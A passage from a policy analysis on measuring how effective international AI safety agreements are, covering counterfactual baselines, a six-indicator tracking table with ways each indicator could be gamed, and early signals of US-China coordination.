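In 2000, Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed a score for how much an international agreement achieves, and applied it to treaties on air pollution in Europe. It compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise and with the best possible result:

effectiveness = (actual − without agreement) / (ideal − without agreement)

A score of 0 means the agreement changed nothing, and 1 means it achieved everything it could. Suppose that independent testers examine 55% of frontier models before release, that the figure would have been 40% without an agreement, and that the ideal is 100%. The score is (55 − 40) / (100 − 40) = 0.25, so the agreement has closed a quarter of the gap between 40% and 100%.

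An auditor can count the 55% if developers publish enough information. The ideal is a matter of judgement, but people can at least debate it openly. Nobody can observe the 40%, and the score is very sensitive to it.

| Tested without an agreement | Effectiveness score |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.10 |
| 55% | 0 |
| 60% | −0.13 |

If researchers knew only that the figure was between 25% and 55%, they could not tell a fairly successful agreement from a useless one.

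The simplest estimate is the level of testing just before the agreement, but testing may have been rising already. Suppose testing covered 30% of models when states signed, and coverage had been growing by five percentage points a year. Two years later, the trend alone would have brought coverage to 40%. Using 30% instead would raise the score from 0.25 to 0.36 by counting growth that would have happened without the agreement.

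Comparing treaty members with non-members introduces selection bias because states choose whether to join. There are too few frontier AI states to correct for this with the matching methods that researchers used on the IMF and nuclear treaties.

Another method is to ask forecasters in advance. Metaculus asked a pair of conditional questions about when AI would become capable of developing AI software. The 12 forecasters who responded gave July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and April 2027 if it did not. A tracker could use similar questions to forecast the share of models that testers will examine in 2029 if the United States and China sign an agreement, and if they do not.

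Asking for forecasts early prevents anyone from choosing a flattering baseline afterwards, but only one of the two forecasts can ever be checked. The United States did not impose the restriction, so Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast conditional on it, and nobody will learn whether that forecast was right. Forecasters may also expect more testing in a world with a treaty because governments in that world are more worried, rather than because the treaty itself increases testing.

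By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories to the Seoul commitments had published a safety framework, four of them before signing. These figures give a rough score for publication alone. If none of the eight that published after signing would have done so without the commitments, the score is (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.5. If four of the eight would have published anyway, it falls to 0.33.

A tracker can also credit several agreements with the same improvement. If it compared today's testing with the same 40% baseline for the EU's code, the White House commitment and the Paris declaration, each would score 0.25 for the same increase of 15 percentage points. It should give them one joint score unless it has evidence of what each one added.

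### A table of indicators

A tracker needs at least one indicator for each step between joining an agreement and reducing risk. Most of the sources for the following six indicators already exist.

| Link and indicator | Source and frequency | Progress | Reversal | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation: compute share of states that have ratified a text with duties on frontier models | Treaty registers, Epoch AI; quarterly | The United States or China ratifies | A member withdraws | Ratify but exempt the main developers |
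| Depth: number of duties that at least one leading developer does not yet meet | Texts, scored by two independent readers; at each new text | A duty forces a change in practice | A revision removes a threshold | Write precise duties that everyone already meets |
| Adherence: share of frontier models that independent testers examined before release | Developers' reports, national institutes; at each release | The share rises in both leading states | A leading model appears without a report | Shorten the tests, or release many minor versions |
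| Verification: share of AI chips that foreign or international inspectors can count | Inspectors' reports; yearly | A first visit to a large site | A state refuses access | Open old sites and build new ones elsewhere |
| Effect on behaviour: releases that a developer delayed or changed because of a foreign finding | Institutes and companies; as cases appear | A first documented case | A release despite an adverse finding | Announce a delay that was already planned |
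| Effect on risk: serious incidents relative to use | OECD incident monitor, EU AI Office; monthly | The rate falls while reporting stays strong | The rate rises | Stop reporting |

In December 2026 the participation indicator is zero, because neither of the two binding agreements sets duties specific to frontier models. The verification indicator is also zero, because no agreement lets inspectors count another state's AI chips. Both indicators will rise when states take the first real step in these areas.

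The adherence indicator can rise without any real improvement in adherence. Suppose developers release ten frontier models and testers examine five of them, a share of 50%. If the developers then release ten small variants of the tested models and submit all the variants for testing, the share rises to 75%, though the same five models remain untested. Counting each model family once, or weighting models by training compute, would prevent this.

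Existing indices have similar loopholes. AGILE gives a country half marks for a comprehensive AI law once a draft is public, even if parliament never passes it. It also gives full marks on one indicator if a national AI strategy discusses ethical risks. A ministry could earn both scores without changing any company's conduct.

Incident counts are also hard to interpret because they depend on how much AI is used and how incidents are reported. Media-reported AI incidents and hazards rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. If AI use grew fivefold over the same period, incidents relative to use fell by about 30%. A new duty to report incidents would raise the count even if it made AI safer.

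The totals are also unstable. Using the OECD's monitor, Zeng and colleagues report that incidents rose by about 4,000, or 104%, in 2024. This implies roughly 650 a month, twice the figure Cormann gave for 2025. The two may define or filter incidents differently. A tracker should keep a dated copy of its data so that users can tell a change of definition from a real change.

Governments will soon game any single indicator they care about. Publishing the six indicators side by side, rather than averaging them into one score, makes gaming more visible, because a state that signs everything but admits no testers will score well on the first row and badly on the rest.

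### Early signals

Most of these indicators will change slowly, but smaller events could show sooner whether coordination is working. As with signatures, an event is stronger evidence if it seldom happens without a real agreement. An event that is five times as likely when a limit is coming as when one is not should raise the 9% forecast of a US–China limit before 2029 to about 33%. A friendly joint statement that is only 1.2 times as likely should raise it to about 11%.

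Use of the US–China incident channel could be one of the stronger signals, particularly if a government reported an accident that embarrassed one of its own companies. A routine test message would show only that the channel works. The two governments may keep real warnings secret, so a lack of public reports does not prove that nobody used the channel. They could solve this by publishing a yearly count of warnings and replies, without describing the incidents.

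A state's acceptance of another state's test would be an even stronger indicator, and it can happen in steps. American and Chinese institutes might first compare scores on a public model. One regulator might then skip its own test because it trusted the other's, and later delay a domestic company's model because of a foreign result. The idea has some support in China, where a report from the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance recommends mutual recognition of regional testing tools, though mainly for developing countries.

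Companies may move before governments do. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A completed exchange with published results would be informative, and one between an American and a Chinese developer would be much more informative.

Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, suggests a modest standard for talks between governments. Each side should see enough of what the other fears, and of how it manages the danger, to keep suspicion from justifying reckless acceleration. She also wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest, which is easy to observe. The talks have some independence if the next AI meeting takes place on schedule after Washington announces new chip controls, but not if Beijing cancels it.

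Whoever runs the tracker should define such signals in advance, because almost any meeting can look like a breakthrough afterwards. For example, a question on the forecasting site Mantic about a shared US–China safety benchmark requires an official document that both governments publish and senior officials endorse, and it lists the ministries whose websites count as evidence. In its reasoning, Mantic considers vague safety language much more likely than such a document.
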